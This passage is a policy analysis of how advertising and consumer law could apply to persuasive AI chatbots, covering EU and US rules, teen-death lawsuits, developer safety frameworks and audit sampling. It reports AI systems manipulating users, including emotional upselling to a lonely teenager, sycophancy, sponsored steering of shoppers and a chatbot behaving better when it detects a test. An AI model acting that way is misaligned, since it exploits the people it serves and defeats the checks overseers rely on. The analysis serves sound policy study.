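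Article 12 may not protect the gambler whose betting company knows that he gives in late on payday. If the company had labelled him as addicted, it would probably be using health data, which Article 12 would prohibit. But if it had recorded only the times of his bets, Article 12 might not stop it from sending him an advertisement at 11 p.m. on payday.

The journalist Ingo Dachwitz argues in *Eine verpasste Chance* (2026) that the Commission ignored its own 570-page study on the failures of online advertising, leaving tracking and the trade in personal data almost untouched.

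### Critics on both sides

Consumer and digital rights groups mostly support the proposal but want it to go further. BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, backs it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, supports the blacklist but criticises the off switch, which she compares to cookie banners. The Commission considered requiring addictive features to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted people to opt in to such features. The record of AdChoices supports Domínguez de Olazábal's criticism, since few people used its opt-out page.

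Industry groups say the EU already has enough law, and Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission the same during the consultation, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objects that the ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider could cover reminders to switch on two-step login. It also argues that companies could not foresee who is vulnerable without watching their users more closely, which data protection law discourages (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). The Austrian branch of the online advertising association makes the same argument about foreseeing emotional distress, according to medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

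An exception for security would easily fix the first objection. The second is serious for a shop that knows little about its customers, although the articles on targeting and pricing do not require sellers to process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. The objection is much weaker for a companion chatbot whose users regularly tell it how they feel, because a company that uses this information to time its offers cannot easily claim that it had no way of noticing those feelings.

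Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, calls the proposal the biggest reform of European consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fits well with existing rules. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) gave their assessments in *Digitalregeln* two days after the draft was published, and the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, and under the published timetable all of them should bind companies by 2030 at the latest. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases, which it cannot do under the present directive. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the package would save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. That figure includes a value for people's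 lost time, so it is less certain than it looks.

### Claims about chatbots and claims by chatbots

American and British advertising regulators have so far dealt more with what companies claim about AI than with what AI tells people. In 2025, for example, the FTC finalized an order against DoNotPay in an ordinary case about unsupported advertising claims. The company had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and it paid $193,000.

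The FTC has been less willing to hold a company responsible for what its software writes. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate product reviews full of invented details. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set the order aside.

Guidance issued by Britain's Advertising Standards Authority in 2026 also covers the claims advertisers make about AI tools, but not what the tools say. It would apply to an advertisement promising that a chatbot will cure insomnia, but not to the same promise made by the chatbot in conversation. Britain's competition regulator has wider powers. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices without first going to court.

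Section 5 of the FTC Act would allow the American agency to go further. If the lonely boy lived in Ohio, the FTC could argue that "I am sad" was deceptive, based on how a reasonable teenager would understand it. It could also argue unfairness, since the upgrades took small sums from many teenagers. Emotional harm does not ordinarily count as substantial injury under the unfairness test, so the money would be the stronger part of the case, unlike in Europe. The federal rule on children's data would not help, because it covers only children under 13. The agency also could not easily write a general rule, because the 1980 law that ended KidVid still restricts unfairness rules on advertising to children.

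On 11 September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they make money from users' engagement, how they test for harm to children and teenagers, and what they tell users and parents. The FTC can demand this information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could show whether companies test emotional messages for their effect on sales, which is the evidence an authority would need in the boy's case.

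### Deaths as a trigger

Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths did more than any study of persuasion to put companion chatbots on the American agenda. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense, sexualised relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

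In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. More families have since sued. The FTC sent its orders 16 days after the Raine complaint, and California passed its law less than a year after Garcia's complaint. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before any court had ordered it to.

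Several states have passed laws on companion chatbots:

- New York's took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a way of detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.
- California's, signed in October 2025, has applied since January 2026. It also requires a protocol for suicidal users, and a disclosure wherever a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. Operators must remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit images from them. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.
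- Connecticut, Washington and Oregon are among the other states with laws of their own.

The New York and California laws respond to the deaths and are much better suited to preventing another one than to limiting persuasion. Neither stops a chatbot from selling upgrades to a lonely teenager. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that provision. An official can check the remaining duties, such as showing a notice and having a protocol, without measuring anyone's state of mind.

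The reminders may have little effect. An AI label made no measurable difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but the experiment tested only adults, in a single conversation about policy. A 14-year-old who has talked to the same character for months might benefit more from an interruption, but nobody has shown this.

States can also use their general consumer laws. Florida, which has sued OpenAI, has a statute against unfair and deceptive practices that directs its courts to give great weight to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret section 5. A state that sues under such a law can therefore draw on decades of advertising cases, but it also faces the same limits. Wrongful-death suits concern whether a company designed its product carelessly. Plaintiffs need only show that the product more likely than not contributed to the death, but even that is hard in the case of a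 single teenager who was already unhappy.

### Washington's attempt to override the states

The federal government has tried harder to restrain state AI laws than to restrict persuasive chatbots. A budget bill included a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law to replace them. The order also told the FTC to explain when state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs require them to deceive people. The agency took up that idea in its July 2026 proposal on steering AI outputs.

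An executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute, so the companion chatbot laws remain binding unless Congress or a court overrides them. They also have some political protection, because the order directed the drafters not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. A state law limiting how chatbots sell to adults would not have that protection. Congress has overridden state advertising rules before, including for cigarettes in 1970.

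## How far does the comparison with advertising hold?

Suppose a couple's gas boiler breaks down. They throw away a leaflet from a heat pump company, then ask a chatbot what to buy and, after ten minutes of questions, order a heat pump. Legislators mostly wrote advertising rules with things like the leaflet in mind, and the conversation may lack every feature those rules rely on.

| What the leaflet is like | What the conversation may be like | Older tool that gets weaker |
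|---|---|---|
| The company paid for it | Nobody paid, or even intended to persuade | Naming the sponsor |
| Every house gets the same words | The model writes new words for each person | Evidence held before publication; the reasonable-consumer test |
| Anyone can read it | Only the couple see it | Complaints by rivals and the public; replies from critics |
| It is plainly an advertisement | The persuasion is part of a useful answer | Labels, time limits and bans by medium |

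### Why the tools weaken

A chatbot can persuade people without a sponsor. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, though Google had not wanted to convince him of anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how this could happen. Developers train models on text that includes manipulative writing, then adjust them based on how people rate their answers. If a confident tone sways the raters, a model may learn to sound authoritative when it is wrong. Deception law still applies, because the FTC need not prove intent. But the paper cites the legal scholar Lauren Willis's finding that courts still treat intent as key evidence.

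The substantiation duty is difficult to meet when the model has not yet written the claim. Willis also doubts that the reasonable-person test suits a message aimed at one individual at one moment of the day. A further doubt is whether companies could monitor or recover every version. This last doubt is weaker for chatbots, since their makers usually store conversations, whereas nobody recorded door-to-door sales pitches in 1965.

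Enforcement of advertising rules has relied on outsiders seeing the ads, which they can't do when the persuasion happens in a private conversation. The Gore campaign could find the word "RATS" in a Republican commercial because the commercial was on television. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks a user what they thought of a political debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate, whose campaign would have no way to see or record it.

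Persuasion is also hard to remove from AI. Congress could ban cigarette commercials from the air and leave the programmes, but a chatbot barred from influencing the couple's choice of heating could not advise them. Burtell and Woodside think a ban on persuasive AI would have to cover much of AI or leave large loopholes, because almost anything can persuade. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no influence on the student.

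People discount puffery such as "the best product ever" when it comes from a seller, but Burtell and Woodside point out that people may believe the same words from a personal assistant they trust. This problem is fairly easy to fix because the FTC's deception test already takes the circumstances of a claim into account.

### Political persuasion

The couple might have heard the same praise of heat pumps because a manufacturer paid for it, because the chatbot's developer cares about the climate, or because a heat pump suits their house. Advertising law deals with the first case and has little to offer on the other two.

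American courts give commercial speech less protection because it proposes a sale. A chatbot that argues for subsidising heat pumps does not propose one, so a restriction on it would probably face *strict scrutiny*, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means of serving it. Few laws survive that test. A false political claim also doesn't lose protection just because it is false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. Courts would almost certainly strike down a duty to substantiate political arguments.

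In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-altered election material, partly because critics could respond to such material with speech of their own. That reasoning applies well to a fake video seen by millions, but poorly to a private conversation, because critics do not know which claims they need to respond to.

Disclosure rules have a better chance in court. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court freed companies to spend on elections, but it upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement that political advertisers identify themselves. A law requiring a campaign's chatbot to name the campaign might therefore stand. Nobody knows whether courts would also accept a law requiring the fuller disclosure that the chatbot has instructions to change the user's mind, which halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

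Other democracies allow more regulation of political advertising. Britain bans it on television and radio, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight. The European Union regulates campaigns' paid messages and their use of personal data, but those rules would not obviously cover a model whose political lean nobody designed.

### A developer's own views

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI then changed Grok's instructions. Researchers have found that several other companies' models give answers to the left of the average American's, perhaps because of the text and human ratings used in training rather than any decision by the developers.

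An AI system's slant can affect people who never ask it for a political opinion. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set to favour one side, and the opinions they gave in a later survey shifted towards that side.

Burtell and Woodside worry that if machines do most of society's persuading, people's beliefs may come to depend on the small group who run the machines. That is hard to describe as a consumer injury. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) offers better terms for this worry. It collects reasons why influence can be wrong, some of which do not require anyone to be deceived or harmed. Influence may put somebody else's interests ahead of the person's own, or give one group power over another, and on one account that power is objectionable even if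 nobody uses it. Advertisers routinely put their own interests first, so advertising law cannot treat that as an offence.

American law would make it difficult to order developers to keep their chatbots' answers balanced. In a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court said that a government may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. It did not decide whether a chatbot's answers count as private speech. President Trump instead ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and neutrality. The order binds companies that want government contracts, and it leaves officials to judge what is neutral.

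Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest journalism as another model. Newspapers have little formal oversight, but training, professional bodies and newsroom habits sustain norms of accuracy and impartiality. Those norms took a long time to form, and many newspapers ignore them. Still, a chatbot that answers questions about the news resembles a newspaper more than a leaflet.

### Persuasion that helps

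In a 2024 experiment published in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and, unlike most effects on political opinion, this one had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and the rest true.

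The same researchers later found that the effect depended mostly on facts and evidence, since it largely disappeared when they told the model not to use them. But in an experiment reported in January 2026, with 2,724 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for the theory or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The ordinary version did nearly the same, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference.

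These results make it hard to regulate a persuasion technique itself, as the bans on subliminal messages did, because the same kind of conversation can talk one person out of a false belief and another into one. A rule on accuracy would do better. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at spreading conspiracy theories. The debunking in the 2024 study was already accurate, so such a rule would not have hindered it.

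Checking accuracy would not catch every problem, though. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention real recent crashes. Many political arguments also depend on values, which a fact-checker cannot mark as true or false.

### Persuasion as a safety risk

AI developers have their own rules for dangerous capabilities, and they disagree about whether those rules should cover persuasion. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, and the company rated several models, including GPT-4o, as medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped persuasion in April 2025.

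OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not say which one it fails. Cigarette advertising would also have failed them, because although smoking kills far more than thousands of people, it takes decades to do so and was not new in 1964.

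OpenAI addresses persuasion through usage policies that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of covert influence campaigns, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It said that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for state bills on content provenance, meaning records of whether a machine made something. Provenance is a poor fit for chatbots, because labeling them as AI does not measurably weaken their persuasion.

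A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Mowshowitz objected that the company no longer even listed persuasion among the risks to research. He had thought that including it was one of the best things about the first version of the framework.

Google did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added a threshold for *harmful manipulation*. A model crosses it if people could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and this would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing such a model. A company spokesperson told Axios that Google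 had built new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

The threshold for manipulation is so high that a chatbot that moved millions of people slightly towards one candidate might never reach it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, introduced lower warning levels for some other dangers, including biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

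As of late 2026 OpenAI had not visibly changed its mind. In August it announced that it would rewrite its framework, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to its models' hacking abilities, not to persuasion. The company's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still linked to its April 2025 announcement. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged the new version similar to the old one.

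European law limits how much a company can decide for itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice on how to do it. The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It describes manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and it emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

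OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, so OpenAI agreed to assess a risk in Europe that it had removed from its own list a few months earlier. Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the duty in the Act binds everyone it covers, and a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the code lets each company define how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories could reach different conclusions about equally persuasive models.

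### The wrong model, or the best one available?

People who think advertising law is the wrong model can point to how people use chatbots. The couple know that the leaflet's author wants their money, but they consult the chatbot much as they would a surveyor or a financial adviser. Many advisers are legally required not only to be truthful but also to put their clients' interests first. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty of loyalty for companies that hold people's data. On this view, advertising law is too permissive, because it lets a chatbot sell to the people who trust it as long as it does not mislead them. It also has almost no rules about a handful of companies shaping what millions of people believe.

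Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users while it makes its money by selling their attention to advertisers. This is a problem for a chatbot funded by advertising, though less so for one funded by subscriptions. It is also unclear what a duty of loyalty would require on political questions. A loyal surveyor recommends the heating that suits the house, but there is no obviously loyal answer to whether the government should subsidise it.

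The case for advertising law is that regulators have used it for decades to separate acceptable from unacceptable persuasion on a large scale, and American courts have accepted much of it. It does not require proof of intent, and it already applies to chatbot companies without a new statute. It also covers wrongdoing by the company itself. Google's manipulation threshold concerns outsiders who misuse its models, and OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning apply to its customers. Neither is designed for a developer that tunes its own chatbot to sell, which advertising revenue gives it a reason to do.

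Advertising law is good at catching lies, but a persuasive chatbot may not need to lie. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, the chatbots relied mostly on long, warm descriptions of the sponsored books, and the FTC would have trouble calling those descriptions deceptive. It could more easily act against a failure to disclose the sponsorship, but labels did little to reduce the chatbots' influence in that experiment.

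## Which of the older methods could be applied to persuasive AI?

In experiments, labels did little to make chatbots less persuasive, but regulators have used seven other methods on advertising. Four could work reasonably well on persuasive AI: banning a specific sales technique, requiring evidence for claims, limiting the use of conversations as data, and making companies disclose their tests. Officials can check a company's records for breaches of these rules without measuring anyone's state of mind. The other three methods have larger gaps.

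| Method | What a regulator would have to prove | Who could enforce it | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a technique | The company told or trained the chatbot to use it | Consumer agency, state attorneys general | Leave nothing in writing |
| Ban a product category or medium | An advertisement appeared | Consumer or media regulator | Move the money elsewhere |
| Protect an age group | The company should have known the user was a child | State attorneys general, parents | Borrow an adult's account |
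| Require evidence for claims | A claim had no support | Consumer agency | Delete the conversations |
| Limit the data used | The company used data without permission | Data protection authority | Persuade with what the person has just typed |
| Require counter-messages | The chatbot promoted one side | A licensing body, if one existed | Add a feeble reply |
| Force disclosure of tests and documents | The company held something back | Courts, consumer agency | Run no tests |

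### Banning a technique

An inspector could check a film for subliminal messages by stepping through it frame by frame. A ban on a chatbot technique needs a similarly simple test. For example, a law could forbid companies to take payment for instructing a chatbot to push a product, the kind of instruction researchers gave the chatbots in the shopping experiment. To enforce this, the regulator would need the instructions and the sponsor's contract, but would not have to show that the chatbot had changed any shopper's choice.

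The Addictive Design Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would stop companies from offering minors chatbots with features such as typing bubbles, avatars and the use of personal information from earlier conversations, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). Parts of the bill would be easy to enforce because anyone can see a typing bubble. But the bill might also ban a tutoring program that remembers which fractions a child got wrong.

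California legislators instead tried to define what they wanted to ban. One version of a 2026 bill barred "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, meaning flattery likely to impair a child's autonomy, decision-making or choice. An enforcer would have to show that the flattery was likely to have this effect, and showing such an effect is also the main difficulty with the EU's ban on manipulative AI.

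A company could get round a ban on instructing a model to push products by training it to do so, using sales data to reward replies that came before a purchase. The ban would have to cover that training too, but training records are much harder for an inspector to read than a sentence of instructions.

### Banning a product category or a medium

Congress took cigarette commercials off television without restricting cigarette advertising in print. The equivalent today might be a ban on gambling advertisements in chatbots, or on all advertisements in them. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists a bill from Senator Markey that would ban all advertising on chatbots.

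Under a ban on advertisements in chatbot conversations, companies would have to remove them, and a regulator could prove a breach with a screenshot. But an American court would ask the government to justify restricting truthful advertising for lawful products, which it did not have to do when the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in 1971. Chatbot companies could also replace the income by taking commissions on sales or, as Meta does, using conversations to choose advertisements that appear elsewhere. A ban would therefore need to cover any payment for influencing an answer, whatever the companies call it.

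Woodcock would go much further and have the FTC treat all advertising as illegal monopolisation, except the minimum needed to make product information available to people who search for it. He argues that courts have never repudiated the mid-century rulings against persuasive advertising, and that advertising that no longer informs anyone deserves no more constitutional protection than false advertising.

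Woodcock's argument suits chatbots quite well, since someone who asks a chatbot to compare washing machines already gets the information an advertisement might have given. But adopting it would require the Supreme Court to abandon the view of advertising it has held since 1976. Free services would also lose their income. Woodcock suggests subsidising the media and online search, perhaps through a tax on firms, but the government would then be paying for the tools people use to find out about it.

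### Protecting an age group

The FTC could not ban television advertising to young children because they watched the same programmes as everyone else. A chatbot talks to one account at a time, so a rule can apply to children without affecting adults if the company knows which users are children.

California has the most developed rule of this kind, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

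According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the version of the bill that legislators debated in July also barred chatbots from asking a child for gifts or other spending, and from facilitating product advertisements during a chat. By default, it limited a child's use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Legislators amended the bill again before Newsom signed it. A rule against asking children for money would cover the companion chatbot that sold a memory upgrade to a lonely boy by telling him it was sad, and the message would prove the breach.

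Companies can avoid such a law if its definitions exclude their products. California's existing law on companion chatbots excludes customer service bots and video game characters, among others. The committee thought that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini could count as companions, but Ambrose argues that laws should treat the two separately. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some key products exempted from safety rules.

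Children can also get round the rules by opening a second account or borrowing a parent's. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the use of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by up to 1,400% after Britain introduced online age checks.

Rules meant to protect children can also burden adults. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticises a Senate bill that states it does not require age verification but sets duties that depend on a user's age. He expects it to push companies into checking everyone's age. He also points out that a 17-year-old does not need a parent's permission to borrow a library book. The evidence that supported KidVid concerned children of six and under, so it does little to show whether a 17-year-old needs protecting from a chatbot.

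### Requiring evidence for claims

A chatbot company cannot collect evidence for every sentence before the model writes it, although the substantiation duty seems to require this. But it could decide before release which claims the chatbot may make about health or money, collect evidence for them, and test whether the chatbot keeps to them. After release, an auditor could check a random sample of real conversations.

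Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 contains an unsupported health claim, such as that a herbal tea cures migraines. An auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such claim, because the chance that none of the 3,000 contains one is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. This is true whether the company holds ten million conversations or ten billion.

The sample has to be larger or smaller depending on what the auditor wants to know:

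| Task | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Find at least one claim, if 1 conversation in 1,000 has one | About 3,000 |
| The same, if the checker misses one bad claim in five | About 3,750 |
| Find at least one, if 1 conversation in 10,000 has one | About 30,000 |
| Estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth either way | About 96,000 |
| Find at least one by sampling only health conversations, if these are 5% of the total and contain all the bad claims | About 150 |

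An auditor who found three bad conversations in a sample of 3,000 could prove a breach, but the true rate might be anywhere from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340. A fine based on the number of people affected would need a larger sample. Software could screen the conversations first. If it flagged all three bad conversations and 1% of the clean ones, experts would have to read about 33 of the 3,000.

Sampling could also reveal steering that involves no false claim. In the shopping experiment, the chatbots wrote longer descriptions of the sponsored books. Nobody could prove bias from one conversation, since some books deserve a longer description. But a consistent difference between sponsored and unsponsored products across several thousand conversations would be hard to explain without bias.

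The existing duty would fit a business's own sales agent best, because it applies to sellers' claims. A court may not treat advice about herbal tea as advertising if nobody paid for it. Congress would probably have to pass a statute to extend the duty to unpaid advice, and a rule about unpaid medical answers would face stronger First Amendment objections.

### Who could read the conversations

Such an audit would require access to private conversations. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that researchers can study much of a social media feed from outside, but only the user and the company can see a chat. Users could donate their conversations, but volunteers might not be typical, and the calculation works only for a random sample.

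In the European Union, conversations about health count as sensitive data, so a company could share them with an outside auditor only with the explicit consent of the people concerned or under a law that authorises the audit and includes safeguards. The Digital Services Act is a partial precedent because it gives approved researchers access to data held by the largest platforms.

The United States has no general privacy statute that would forbid an audit, although companies are bound by their own privacy promises and by state laws. A 1986 federal law also limits what companies that store people's communications can give the government, but it is unclear whether it covers chatbots. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, federal judges ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, more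 than 6,000 times the sample in the calculation. Removing names helps, but people also type in their employers and diagnoses, so it would be safer for the auditor to read a smaller sample on the company's own computers.

Privacy rules can also require companies to delete evidence that auditors need. Under the July version of California's bill, a company would have to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. An auditor would then have to draw the sample within two days or use simulated children. Simulated children raise no privacy problem, but a company could make its chatbot behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions during testing.

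### Limiting the data used

A data rule could require a company to use a conversation only to answer the person, and to ask separately before using it for advertising. A European authority could enforce this without showing that anyone bought anything. Utah has a narrow rule of this kind. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), companies that run mental health chatbots there may not sell or share identifiable health information gathered from users.

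This would do little to reduce persuasion within a conversation, since personal information barely helped chatbots to persuade people in the British experiments, but it would protect what people confide. Belli notes that social media companies had to infer people's weaknesses from their behaviour, while chatbot users state them outright. Consent remains the weak point, as it was with cookie notices, unless the law bans some uses even when people consent.

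### Requiring counter-messages

A chatbot could present opposing arguments more easily than the stations that had to broadcast anti-smoking messages, because it can write a reply as long and detailed as the original argument. A law might require a chatbot that promotes a sponsored product to state the product's main drawbacks and name a cheaper alternative.

A company would have little reason to write good arguments against its own message, whereas anti-smoking groups wrote their own commercials. An independent chatbot with no sponsor could do it better, and companies could offer it through a button marked "second opinion". Nobody has tested whether people would press it, and the record of opt-out pages is not encouraging. On political questions, an American law requiring balance would probably fail in court. The method is most promising for products with established risks, where the government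 could write the message, as it does for cigarette packs.

### Forcing disclosure of documents and tests

Litigation forced tobacco companies to release files they had written decades earlier. For AI, a regulator would mostly want records of the experiments in which companies compare versions of a chatbot to see which one keeps people talking or buying. In its inquiry into companion chatbots, the FTC asked for some of this information.

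Leaks have already prompted officials to act. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* describes an internal Meta document, which Reuters revealed, that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Senator Josh Hawley then demanded documents from the company, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to technology companies. Because the document showed what Meta permitted, no one had to infer it from the chatbot's behaviour.

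A company that expects to disclose its tests may stop running them, or run them through its lawyers and claim legal privilege, as tobacco companies did. The law would therefore have to require certain tests as well as their disclosure. California's bill did this by requiring a risk assessment and independent audits. The lead auditor would have to certify the results under penalty of perjury (CalMatters, *SB 1119*).

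### Where the authority could sit

A consumer agency such as the FTC could apply most of these methods. The FTC can already demand records, and the bans on deceptive and unfair practices cover chatbots without a new law. But the FTC has done badly when it relied on general powers against a large industry, and the 1980 limits on its rules about children's advertising are still in force.

In Europe, data protection authorities have strong powers over companies, though they can be slow to act, as they were with Meta. They can do little about a chatbot that misleads people without misusing their data.

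**A licensing body** would have the most leverage, as the FCC had over television stations. No chatbot company needs a licence to operate in the United States. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act comes closest to requiring one. Providers of AI agents would register with the FTC, which would list those that meet privacy and security standards. Requiring a licence to speak would raise constitutional problems. The Supreme Court accepted licensing for broadcasters because the airwaves had room for only a few stations, which is not true of chatbots.

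**State attorneys general** won the tobacco settlement, and they can act when the federal government does not. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies complaining about flattering and delusional replies. California's bill would give its attorney general the audit reports. The main risk is that Congress will override state laws, as it did for cigarettes in 1970.

Courts can force companies to hand over documents, but only in cases that people bring. A shopper who pays $30 too much for a hotel because the chatbot earns a commission will probably never find out, and would not sue over $30.

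Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* proposes having a health agency regulate AI companions. A health agency would be better suited to companion chatbots, where the worry is loneliness and self-harm, than to sponsored shopping advice. It would need a clear mandate from Congress, since the FDA lost its first attempt to regulate tobacco for lack of one.

State attorneys general look like the best choice in the United States for now, provided a statute gives them specific duties to enforce and the right to see audits. In Europe, data protection authorities and consumer authorities would probably continue to split the work, the first policing the use of conversations and the second policing what chatbots say to sell things.

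### What reformers propose

Belli, who co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, wants outside audits written into law. He compares AI with food, for which the law defines what is safe and officials take samples to check. An AI company, by contrast, defines the harm, chooses the test and publishes the result. In his experience, access that companies grant voluntarily is unreliable. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders used to monitor its platforms.

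The nearest precedent is the FTC's check on alcohol companies. Nearly all of them began to follow their own advertising code after the agency published its findings, and publication seems to have mattered. California's audit reports would be confidential under the July bill, while South Carolina's 2026 law on the design of online services for children requires companies to post theirs, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026* (2026).

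Others want to give parents more control. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, proposes custodial accounts and regular safety disclosures. Ambrose prefers parental controls to time limits set by law. Since few people used the AdChoices opt-out page, the default settings probably matter more than the controls. A chatbot that starts in a restricted mode protects a child whose parents never open the settings.

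The most ambitious proposal is a duty of loyalty, like the one Balkin suggested for companies that hold people's data. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, apply it to AI agents. The duty would fall on the companies, because software cannot own assets or pay damages. They would have to:

- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent;
- not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
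- use data from the work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to anything else;
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

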